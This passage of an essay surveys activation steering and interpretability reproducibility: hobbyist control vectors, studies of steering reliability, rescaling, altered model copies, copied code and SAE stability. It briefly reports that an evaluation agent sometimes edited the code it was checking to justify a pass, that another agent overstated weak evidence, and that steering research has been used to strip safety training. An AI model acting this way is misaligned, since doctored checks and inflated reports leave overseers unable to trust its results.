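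In the version released that July, jukofyork subtracted the matching neutral activation from each dark and each cheerful one, giving aᵢ and bᵢ. For any direction u, one can then calculate

Σ (aᵢ · u)(bᵢ · u).

If dark prompts move the activation by 3 along u and cheerful ones move it by −2, each pair contributes their product, −6, and the negative sign shows that the two traits are opposites along u. If they move it by 3 and 2, each pair contributes 6, and u is one of the unwanted directions. jukofyork looked for directions along which the traits were strongly opposed. The standard two-set method did much worse on the same data, and nearly every sentence started with "he" or something similar. Subtracting the average, as repeng does, may have contributed, though nobody tested this.

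jukofyork also left out the last layer, where activations could be 10 to 100 times as large as in the layer before. The general advice was to lower the strength when using several vectors together. Others discussed rescaling activations after steering. One writer built a page of sliders for mixing the vectors but had to restart llama.cpp's server after each adjustment.

All of them judged success by reading the stories. jukofyork ran the same opening through Gemma 2 with and without the dark vector and posted the results. By the day after uploading the files, jukofyork had read three of the five test stories. The person judging knew which stories used the vector and had usually made it. jukofyork wished for "some objective way to test" the models and admitted to being able to tell only whether the writing was broken or looked good.

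The participants reported failures. ChuckMcSneed made a vector that removed stock phrases from ordinary fiction but found that it didn't remove them from erotic fiction. A second vector, made for erotic fiction, left the model incoherent. ChuckMcSneed thought the erotic writing in the training data had so little variety that the model had no alternatives to the clichés.

### How reliably steering works

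Reading a few stories can show that a vector has an effect, but not how often it fails. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. Each question had one answer that showed the trait and one that didn't. For each set, they made a vector by averaging the difference in activations between the two answers over 250 training questions. They then added the vector at one layer of Llama 2 7B and measured the gap between the logits of the two answers on 500 new questions.

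On average, steering moved the gap in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions it moved the gap the other way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. The model can still prefer the intended answer after such a reversal, as it does when the gap falls from 1 to 0.5. A hobbyist who tried one vector on three or four stories could easily miss these reversals, or see several by chance and give up on a good vector.

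Reversals were rarer when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. jukofyork's check of leaving out prompts was sensible because it tests for a related kind of consistency. Vectors made from 5 to 30 random training examples varied widely, which supports jukofyork's doubts about five prompts. With 200 to 500 examples, the vectors were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so averaging needed far fewer samples than jukofyork's rule for PCA would suggest, and hand-edited pairs may need even fewer.

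Rewording the prompts changed the vectors a great deal but had little effect on how well they worked. Across seven ways of presenting the training questions, the similarity between vectors for the same trait ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no version clearly worked best. The trait mattered most. Daniel Tan and colleagues had earlier found that the same traits were easy or hard to steer in both Llama 2 7B and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that builds on that study, vectors also had weaker effects when the instructions differed from those in training, and they carried over best when the model already showed the trait without steering. jukofyork's weakest vector, for lawful against chaotic societies, stayed the weakest after a rewrite of its prompts. ChuckMcSneed's trouble moving a vector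 between kinds of fiction also fits these results.

All of that evidence comes from questions with fixed answers. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) ran the first large test with human readers, reported in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a variant of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people on how intense the emotion was and how easy the text was to understand. A strength of about 0.15 reliably increased the emotion and kept the text comprehensible.

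The strength setting accounted for much of the variation in ratings for disgust and fear, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect size for surprise was only 0.04. The vectors for disgust and fear came from fewer than 900 example texts each, while the one for surprise came from 5,839, which suggests that more data doesn't make up for a model representing a trait poorly.

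Diallo and colleagues also had the language model score its own text for clarity. Its scores correlated well with people's on average (0.78), but the correlation in individual comparisons ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. A hobbyist could use such scores to notice when a vector is making the text unclear, but not to judge whether a story is good.

The way text breaks down under strong steering is well documented. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) says these methods largely preserve quality, but this is true only at moderate strengths. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. Quality fell substantially at strengths above 2, though larger models withstood stronger steering.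 The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news in a summary steered to be positive, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Vogel had seen something similar in early 2024, when Mistral kept returning to the pandemic.

The steering strengths of 2 in that study, 0.15 in the study of emotions and 2 in Vogel's essay are not comparable, because the vectors have different lengths and the researchers added them to different numbers of layers. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) found that, among four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, those with longer residual stream vectors needed a wider range of strengths. This is a good reason to adjust steering vectors for the growth of activations from layer to layer, as jukofyork had already done.

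### Steering or just asking

Vogel thought vectors and prompts were simply different, and that a vector's advantage was its adjustable strength. The study of summaries supports this for small models. Llama 3 1B wrote news summaries with an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting matched steering and hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

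Combining a steering vector with a matching prompt worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with such a prompt changed the sentiment about as much as a vector at 1.5 alone. jukofyork's users were in effect already doing this when they asked for a grim story with the dark vector switched on. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested 29 steering strengths with 25 different numbers of examples in the prompt, and likewise found that steering and examples jointly affect a model's behaviour.

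Prompting also did well in a harder comparison. The AxBench benchmark requires a model to work a given concept into its replies. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used vectors trained on AxBench and measured how much accuracy models lost on short versions of two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school maths.

| Model | General knowledge, unsteered | With concept prompt | Maths, unsteered | With concept prompt |
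|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.0% | 53.7% | 79.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.0% | 62.1% | 93.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 74.0% | 63.8% | 97.0% | 93.4% |

Prompting also reduces accuracy, at least when the concept has nothing to do with the question. It was still the most accurate method compared in five of the six cases, and its results generally varied less from concept to concept than the vectors' results did.

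Vogel had also argued that users would find it very hard to override a control vector with prompts, because the vector acts on every token. In the essay's example, a vector kept a car dealership's assistant talking about cars when a customer asked about planets. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tested attempts to suppress a concept, and scores again varied more for vectors than for prompts. Vectors that acted only on the prompt gave a better balance between resisting such attempts and keeping the model useful than vectors that acted on the whole text.

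### Little use in academic papers

repeng's documentation asks academic users to cite the library along with the 2023 paper, but papers that name repeng or llama.cpp as their steering tool are hard to find. *Belief Dynamics* links to a different open-source library, called steering-vectors, and the team behind the study of summaries published its own code. Researchers may have used repeng without mentioning it. bamdad, for one, found its faults while building a study on it.

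Convenience probably explains much of this. In early 2024, a user called peerschuett asked in the llama.cpp thread how to get at the activations and said they were "a bit lost in the codebase". The username matches the name of Peer Schütt, a co-author of the study with human raters. slaren explained which functions to call but warned that efficient steering would require changing llama.cpp's own code. A researcher who already works in Python can do the same thing with a hook and a few lines of code.

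repeng has limits of its own. It could not train vectors on mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, for which jukofyork's separate code did produce vectors. jukofyork collected activations from models compressed to four bits per weight, and people then used the vectors on models compressed in llama.cpp's different format. *Steering Under Compression* compares steering at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but with the software that jukofyork used for collecting activations, not llama.cpp.

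People have moved between the two communities more readily than software has. Theia Vogel's home page describes past independent research and work at Nous Research, which builds open-source AI. Vogel now studies the personas of language models in the Alignment of Complex Systems group and still maintains repeng.

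## Changes to methods, models and code that nobody reviewed

Someone unhappy with how a model responds to steering can change the method (for example, the formula for adding the vector), train the model further, or edit the steering tool's code. Other people may come to rely on any of these changes, but only some are reviewed first.

| Change | Usual check before others use it |
|---|---|
| Method, in a paper | Referees judge the experiments, often after people have started using the method |
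| Method, in a forum thread | Somebody tries it and reads the output |
| Weights, in a copy uploaded to Hugging Face | Whatever tests the uploader chooses to run |
| Code, in a library's official version | Automatic tests and a maintainer's review |
| Code, in a fork or copied notebook | Whether it runs |

### Rescaling after steering

jukofyork proposed a change of method in *Great work!*, a short Hugging Face thread addressed to the author of a wrapper, a small program that adds control vectors to other software. The wrapper would measure the activation's length, add all the vectors, and then scale the result back to the original length. jukofyork had published eight sets of vectors, some of which overlapped, so combining them was "very hit or miss". Rescaling would prevent the total from growing so large that the model wrote gibberish, and users would only have to choose the proportions.

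jukofyork hadn't tried this, because llama.cpp's code was too awkward to change. The wrapper's author had been wondering about the same thing and had it working by the second reply: "It seems to work fine, but I haven't done any comparisons yet."

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the control vector is v = (4, −3). Both have length 5. Their sum, (7, 1), has length √50, or about 7.07. Rescaling multiplies the sum by 5/7.07 to give (4.95, 0.71), which has length 5 again and the same direction as (7, 1).

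The next component reads the residual stream only after normalisation. RMSNorm divides (7, 1) by 5 and (4.95, 0.71) by 3.54. Both become (1.4, 0.2), so the component computes the same output for both. LayerNorm also gives the same result for the two vectors.

But the component adds its output to the residual stream itself, which still has its length. If the component adds (0, 2), the two versions start to differ.

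| | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| After steering | (7, 1) | (4.95, 0.71) |
| Input to the next component | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| After that component adds (0, 2) | (7, 3) | (4.95, 2.71) |
| Input to the component after it | (1.30, 0.56) | (1.24, 0.68) |

The same (0, 2) has a larger effect when the stream is shorter. Rescaling has the same effect on the model's predictions as leaving the sum at (7, 1) and multiplying everything that later components add by 1.41. Those components might develop the steered idea further or cancel it.

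Many hobbyists steer a range of layers, and rescaling then gives the next layer's control vector extra weight too. If we ignore what the model's components add, applying v a second time turns the activation by another 18.4 degrees without rescaling and 22.5 degrees with it. A strength of 1.0 therefore steers more strongly in a program that rescales.

The change in length depends on the angle between the two vectors. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give the ratio of the new length to the old as

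√(1 + (2λ μ·h + λ²) / ‖h‖²),

where μ is the steering vector scaled to length one and λ is its strength. In the example μ·h is zero and λ is 5, so the ratio is √2. If μ points partly against h, the sum can be shorter than h, and rescaling stretches it. If μ points exactly along h, adding it only makes the activation longer, and rescaling undoes the steering completely.

### What researchers found about keeping the length

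In *Angular Steering* (2025), Vu and Nguyen rotate activations towards a behaviour instead of adding a vector. They argue that steering should change only an activation's direction, because normalisation removes its length anyway. That is true of the input the next component receives, but their own equations show each component adding its output to the stream before normalisation, where length matters.

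You et al. also rotate activations, but choose how far to rotate them for each token. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average multiple-choice score from 38% to 53%, while ordinary addition raised it to 41%. Written answers improved from 48% to 55% on a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness. However, in a test on the version of the model without instruction training, rotating at full strength made 97% of the answers truthful but only 12% informative.

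Unlike addition, rotation keeps an activation's length and controls the angle for each token. Adding a fixed vector turns some activations much further than others. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied the effects of length and angle separately. They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic language. One comparison, which the wrapper's author hadn't made, was between plain addition and addition followed by rescaling. The two behaved very similarly at every strength.

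Aparin and Gaintseva also compared methods that turned every activation to the same angle but gave it different lengths. With strong steering, keeping the original length made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Making the activation 20% longer reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8, while success at the steering task changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a strongly steered activation needs the extra length to also hold the rest of the context.

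They criticize rescaling after addition more strongly in their LessWrong summary, *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, where they write that it makes the generated text worse. The paper's results show only small differences. The experiments used one vector at one layer, three-quarters of the way through each model, so few later components could gain weight. jukofyork was mainly thinking of several vectors at once, usually at many layers, where rescaling could matter more.

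Other researchers keep the length for reasons that may not apply to every model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) restores the length after steering because activations at a given layer tend to have similar lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva found this roughly true of the Llama and Qwen models they tested, where lengths at the last prompt token typically varied by 6% to 9% of the average. In Gemma 2 9B, the lengths varied by 53%. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a study of defences against harmful requests, rotation, which preserves length, worked better than a matched form of addition. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) kept the length in all its steering experiments, but always together with a cap on activations and a penalty for repetition, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

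There is still no standard practice. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adjusts the steering vector's length but not the activation's. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's, so a strength of 0.5 would add a vector of length 2.5 to the activation (3, 4), which has length 5. *Calibrating activation vectors using norm*, a forum post, proposes something similar, using the average activation length at each layer over a few prompts. The post raises the concern that later layers dilute a vector added at an early one. Rescaling makes that dilution worse because it gives later layers more weight.

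*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the same coefficient can mean different amounts of steering in two of the best-known academic methods, so academics as well as hobbyists left the meaning of the coefficient unsettled.

### Altered copies of models

Changes to a model's weights are harder to examine than changes to a formula, because a reader can't tell what someone did to billions of numbers by looking at them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and trained them further, quantised them (stored them with fewer bits) or merged them with other models' weights.

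In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five had been trained further and the rest were quantised copies. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and both had been trained further.

Models derived from other models tend to have shorter documentation than their parents. On Hugging Face, a third of all models have no model card, which is the description of a model. Nearly all models with known parents or children do have one, but a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may be adequate if it refers the reader to the parent's, but an interpretability researcher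 also needs to know what changed, and the parent's card can't contain that.

Sometimes even a model's parent is unknown. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which lists 143 models in the Qwen 2.5 7B family, puts models with missing family information in the same category as original base models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) studies how to infer a family tree afterwards, but assumes that no generation is missing. That assumption can fail on a public site, where an owner may never have uploaded an intermediate version.

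An SAE or probe made for the original model usually loads on an altered copy without an error, since further training rarely changes how many numbers each activation contains, but its results may be wrong. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a probe computes 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second and answers "yes" above 4.5. For (3, 4) it gets 5.0, a yes. If further training shifts every activation by (−1, 0), the same text gives (2, 4), and the probe gets 4.4, a no. The model may represent the text as it did before, apart from the shift, but the probe's threshold is now in the wrong place. The same can happen to an SAE's features.

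A steering vector would still work after this particular change, because it is the difference between two activations and both have shifted equally. This may partly explain why the user gghfez started a discussion titled "These seem to work with finetunes too" under jukofyork's vectors on Hugging Face. But real training can also change directions, and then a steering vector may fail too.

Testing an altered copy of a model on prompts alone can be misleading. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much activation lengths varied in Llama 3.1 8B and in Meta's instruction-trained version of it. At the last token of the prompt, the variation was similar, at 8.8% of the average length for the base model and 8.0% for the instruction-trained one. Over the text the models generated, it was 89.6% for the base model and 12.5% for the instruction-trained one. Some of this gap probably comes from the base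 model writing less orderly text. But someone who checked an SAE only on prompts could easily conclude that it suited both models.

Academic researchers face this problem too. The models in *Pando* are altered copies of Gemma 2 2B, while the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on Google's original. A sensible precaution is to run the same texts through both models, compare how well the SAE reconstructs each model's activations, and retest any probe on labelled examples from the copy.

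People have also used published steering research to remove the safety training from open models.

### Forks, copied code and AI-written code

When software lacks a feature, users often add it to their own copy, called a fork. For example, gghfez posted about using forks to get control vectors working in tabbyAPI and ExUI. Forks get later fixes from the main project only if their owners add them.

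Copying a single file leaves even less of a connection to the original project. The safety package panda-guard contains a file that someone adapted in September 2024 from the code for the 2023 paper on representation engineering. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_control_reading_vec* includes an option, off by default, that does what jukofyork suggested. It records each activation's length, adds the vector and scales the result back to that length.

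The file also shows some of the risks of copying. Steering should skip the filler tokens that pad out short texts in a batch. A comment in the code reads, "only tested this on left padding". If the code can't locate the filler tokens, it steers them too, and the line that would warn the user is disabled.

The activations that the code saves for later inspection can also mislead users. The code saves the activation from before steering if the user steers every token, but the one from after steering if the user steers only certain positions, because in that case it also overwrites the saved copy. Someone comparing the two settings could mistake this for a difference in the model.

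The file does check whether a layer returns a tuple or a bare tensor, so the change in Transformers that broke many uses of `output[0]` would not have affected it.

Copied code also keeps its original design. The official code for representation engineering and for another well-known steering method replaces parts of the model with custom wrappers, and panda-guard's copy still does this. The steering_vectors library uses hooks instead. Its documentation warns that wrappers need new code for each type of model and can cause unexpected behaviour if users don't realise that the model's structure has changed.

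When Larson released TransformerLens 3.0, the announcement included a plan for a tool that would use Claude to draft the adapter for a new type of model. A contributor would supply the model's Hugging Face architecture name and receive a draft to start from. Larson called this a first step towards possibly automating the whole job.

Adapters are a good place to try this because Hugging Face's version of the model gives an independent reference to check them against. Every new adapter, whether written by a person or an AI, has to go through TransformerLens' verification suite as part of its pull request, though its checks are looser for hooks and weight processing than for the model's output.

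Larson also wants people to be able to add models without knowing the library's internals well. This should bring in more contributors, but some of them won't be able to judge what Claude has written. More of the reviewing would then fall to Larson, who was already short of time, so adapters could be drafted faster but then wait for review.

An AI-written notebook for a new experiment is riskier than an adapter because there is usually no known correct output to check it against, and no maintainer has to accept the notebook before its author reports a result.

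### Is it worth waiting for review?

Much of this work would never happen if it needed approval first. jukofyork made the suggestion in one message, and trying it took the wrapper's author very little effort. If rescaling had ruined users' stories, they could have gone back to the previous version the same day. Requiring a controlled study for every such idea would mostly lead hobbyists to try fewer of them.

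Open threads also attract testers with different models and software. The discussions under jukofyork's vectors include one about a model made of eight 22-billion-parameter experts, one about steering grammar, and one about a version of Command R that might need its last two layers left out. People also report failures there that would be hard to publish, such as ChuckMcSneed's with erotic fiction, so readers can avoid repeating them.

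Formal review doesn't guarantee the right comparison either. *Spherical Steering* is on the programme of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, but it took another study, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, to show that preserving the length of the activations was probably not the main source of the method's advantage. ICML lists that study too.

However, when twenty people try the same rescaling wrapper on different stories and at different strengths, their results are weaker evidence than twenty independent tests. The testers know what the change is supposed to do, and those who see nothing interesting may not post. If they all use the same copied code, its faults affect all their results. The failures they report may help readers of that thread, but researchers elsewhere are unlikely to find them.

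The person who makes a change saves an afternoon by not comparing the new version with the original, but later users may spend much longer working out why a vector is stronger in one program than in another. This matters little for a hobbyist's story, but it matters more when someone uses an altered model or a copied file in research, because readers of the paper may not know about the change.

A basic comparison would have been easy for rescaling. A discussion under jukofyork's vectors describes a quick test at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Running ten prompts this way with and without rescaling would have shown whether the change did anything noticeable, though not which version wrote better stories. An option to turn rescaling off, like the one in panda-guard's copy, would let users make the comparison themselves.

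## What shared tools have and have not done for reproducibility

A rerun uses the original code on the same data, while a replication uses new code for the same experiment. A result is robust if it also survives reasonable changes to the method, such as another way of scoring the effect. Shared libraries have made replications much easier to write but have done less for reruns. Their common settings can also make a fragile result look robust, because everyone who checks it makes the same choices.

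### Rerunning the original code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were code repositories that people had published with their papers. AI agents had produced the other twenty, half by repeating established studies and half by working on open questions. An evaluation agent based on Anthropic's Claude Code ran each project's code, tried to reproduce the results and filled in a checklist. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often because of missing packages, trouble loading a model or activations with the wrong shape.

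That figure overstates how much of the work was unusable. A project counted as failing if it failed a single item, and the agent had to pass an item in all three of its runs for it to count as a pass. In the AI-generated projects, many errors came early in a notebook, and the agent that wrote the notebook fixed them a few steps later.

Other failures were more serious. The published repository for a paper on removing knowledge from models lacked the code for two of the experiments. Another repository contained a notebook that wouldn't open because its file was missing some closing brackets. In an AI-generated study of how a language model completes acronyms, the rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

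A shared library can prevent some of these problems. Standard names for a model's parts should reduce shape errors, and Murano checks before each step that the inputs exist and have the expected type. But a library can't supply a missing script, and it adds another dependency whose version has to match. For instance, a 2024 notebook that reads `output[0]` from a Llama layer needs a Transformers version from that time.

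Trained components can also be hard to reproduce. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope SAEs but not the code or data behind them, so outsiders can use the SAEs but can't rerun their training. A hobbyist who did similar work on Llama 3.2 3B published the code, data and trained SAEs, but a reader later asked why the project had been taken down.

Checking all this takes time that referees rarely have. The people who judged the same projects for Bai and colleagues needed 2.2 hours on average, and often more than three for a human-written repository, which took the agent about an hour. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, and 51 that they missed. Its agreement with the human judges fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it. It also needed supervision because in early runs it sometimes edited the code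 it was checking to justify a pass.

### Writing the experiment again

Murano's two reproductions show how far a replication with new code can get. One repeats the Mary and John study of GPT-2, and the other Marks and Tegmark's experiment on true and false statements in Llama 2 13B. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare these results with the originals:

| Result | Original | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that supply "Mary" | Layer 9, heads 6 and 9; layer 10, head 0 | Same three |
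| Heads that work against "Mary" | Layer 10, head 7; layer 11, head 10 | Same two |
| How often a head's output ranks the name it read among the top five tokens | 100% | 96–100% |
| Earlier heads change where the three heads attend | Yes | For two of the three |
| Earlier heads change what the three heads copy | No | No |
| Share of the true–false gap closed by adding the truth vector | 85% | 88% |
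| Share closed by subtracting it from true statements | 97% | 98% |

The partial match concerns a central step in the original explanation, where earlier heads are supposed to stop the three heads from attending to "John", the repeated name. When Bayat Makou and colleagues disrupted this signal, the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" fell for two of the heads, by 29% and 23% of the gap between the normal and altered runs, and rose by 5% for the third. They also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, whose accuracy differed from the original by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons. They didn't test whether other prompts or settings would remove these differences, and they present the case studies as a demonstration of the software, not a test of reproducibility.

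The new code for testing every attention head was short, at 17 statements in Murano and 35 in nnsight. The nnsight project has also been building tutorials that reproduce results from recent papers, and readers can adapt these tutorials to other models or run them remotely. The tutorials are probably a poor guide to how often replications fail, because people who want to teach a method choose results that work.

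The most widely replicated finding in the field is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The head that copied "Hart" after the second "Alex" in StefanHex's two-layer model works this way. According to Trott, researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, where they appear at similar relative depths and develop similarly during training. Researchers haven't settled how directly these heads contribute to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

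AI agents can now write replications too, with mixed results. One agent that Bai and colleagues tested repeated the Mary and John study. The circuit (set of components) that the agent picked out kept −4.2% of the model's performance, but the agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published conclusion from its training data.

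### Two studies, one library

Suppose any given implementation has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a fault that produces a particular false result. If two groups write their code separately, both will have the fault about 1 time in 400. If they use the same library, the chance that both have it is still 1 in 20, so the second study adds almost no protection against that fault. The second study can still catch other mistakes, such as a badly chosen set of prompts.

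The Mary and John result does well by this standard. The original code used an early version of TransformerLens, which reimplements GPT-2, whereas Murano uses nnsight with Hugging Face's version of the model. A fault in either library is therefore unlikely to explain why both studies found the same five heads. But both studies used the same GPT-2 weights, so their agreement doesn't show whether another model trained in the same way would have these heads.

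When a paper names its library, readers can easily judge what software its results depend on, but many dependencies are less visible. For example, nnterp and Murano are both built on nnsight.

### How much of a behaviour a circuit explains

Even with correct code, the score for a circuit can depend on how the researcher measures it. The original Mary and John study reported that its circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. The score is called faithfulness:

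faithfulness = 100 × (margin with only the circuit intact) / (margin of the full model),

where the margin is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". To measure it, the researcher leaves the circuit alone and ablates everything else, which means replacing those activations with something uninformative.

Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, an average over other prompts, or the activation from one altered prompt. They can replace the whole output or only what the component sends to one later component, at every token or only at some. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. When they varied the choices for the Mary and John circuit, some versions scored above 100% and others below 0%. A score below 0% would mean that the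 circuit makes "John" more likely than "Mary".

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. The original study averaged the margins first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. The percentages also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands, presumably where the full model's margin was close to zero.

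The method used to remove a connection can affect which connections seem to belong to a circuit, as well as the circuit's score. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that other researchers had built from known programs, so the right answer was known. One of these models calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another text changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero deprives the model of the positions, so the connection looks essential.

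An earlier study had treated the connection as part of the correct circuit and found that three automatic circuit-finding methods failed to recover the whole circuit. Those methods used replacements from other texts, which gave no basis for including the connection. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The earlier failure came from combining two definitions of a circuit in one comparison, not from a fault in the methods.

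Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that works with TransformerLens models and lets users choose among all three kinds of replacement. A library with a single default would produce more agreement between studies, but part of that agreement would come from the default.

Trott found a milder case of the same problem with heads that attend to the previous token. A second measure, which divided a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, gave the same results for when these heads appear in training but different results for where they sit in the model.

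Benchmarks such as MIB remove many accidental differences between studies by giving researchers common models, tasks and scores. Researchers must still decide which kind of ablation suits a particular question. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) addresses a related weakness, the habit of treating a published circuit as the correct answer. It tests rankings of circuits on four well-known tasks, including the Mary and John one, and on InterpBench, a set of partly artificial models with known computations. The benchmark starts from the published circuits and scores them alongside new candidates.

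### SAEs that start from a different seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If SAEs find the features that a model really uses, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They called a feature shared if the other SAE had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that write it back.

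Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features had good descriptions, so someone browsing them would have no reason to suspect that another training run would not produce them.

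Earlier results had been more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and early studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. That work used smaller SAEs of an older type, ReLU. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among ReLU SAEs than among the newer TopK SAEs, and less agreement as SAEs got larger.

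Public SAEs can hide this problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the common seed. The group could have made no mistake and still have measured a property of the release instead of the model. A second study with Gemma Scope wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would use SAEs with the same seed.

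Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group almost never did. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the SAEs were smaller and a match in one set of weights was enough.

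The unstable features, those that did not reappear, also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their being active less often, and the damage was still much smaller. The descriptions of unstable features were more often about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, but each SAE divided it differently. Similarly, two people can describe every point on a map, one using distances north and east and the other using distances northeast and northwest.

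This suggests that conclusions about a whole set of features are safer than conclusions about a single one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that SAEs can behave alike without containing the same features. Researchers whose work depends on one named feature should therefore check whether it appears in an SAE trained from another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a remedy for people who publish SAEs. They pooled the features from several training runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations about as well.

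The features can also change when the text changes slightly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after a rewording designed to change them. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the index is 15/25, or 0.6.

| SAE | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
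|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Averaged across layers, swapping one word for a synonym replaced about nine of the top 20 features in GPT-2 but only two or three in Gemma 2. Some of this change comes from the model itself, since GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the one-word substitutions. A faithful SAE should show a change when the model's computation changes. But the difference between GPT-2 and Gemma 2 is large enough that a researcher's choice of SAE could determine whether an interpretation looks stable.

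### Good scores from untrained networks

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so a method that finds meaningful structure in one deserves suspicion. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether the model could use each description to recognise where the feature was active.

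In many cases, the random models scored close to the trained ones. The method did fail, as it should have, in a test that gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. This suggests that the scores were close because a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find features for individual words, and a description such as "the word 'river'" is accurate and easy to test.

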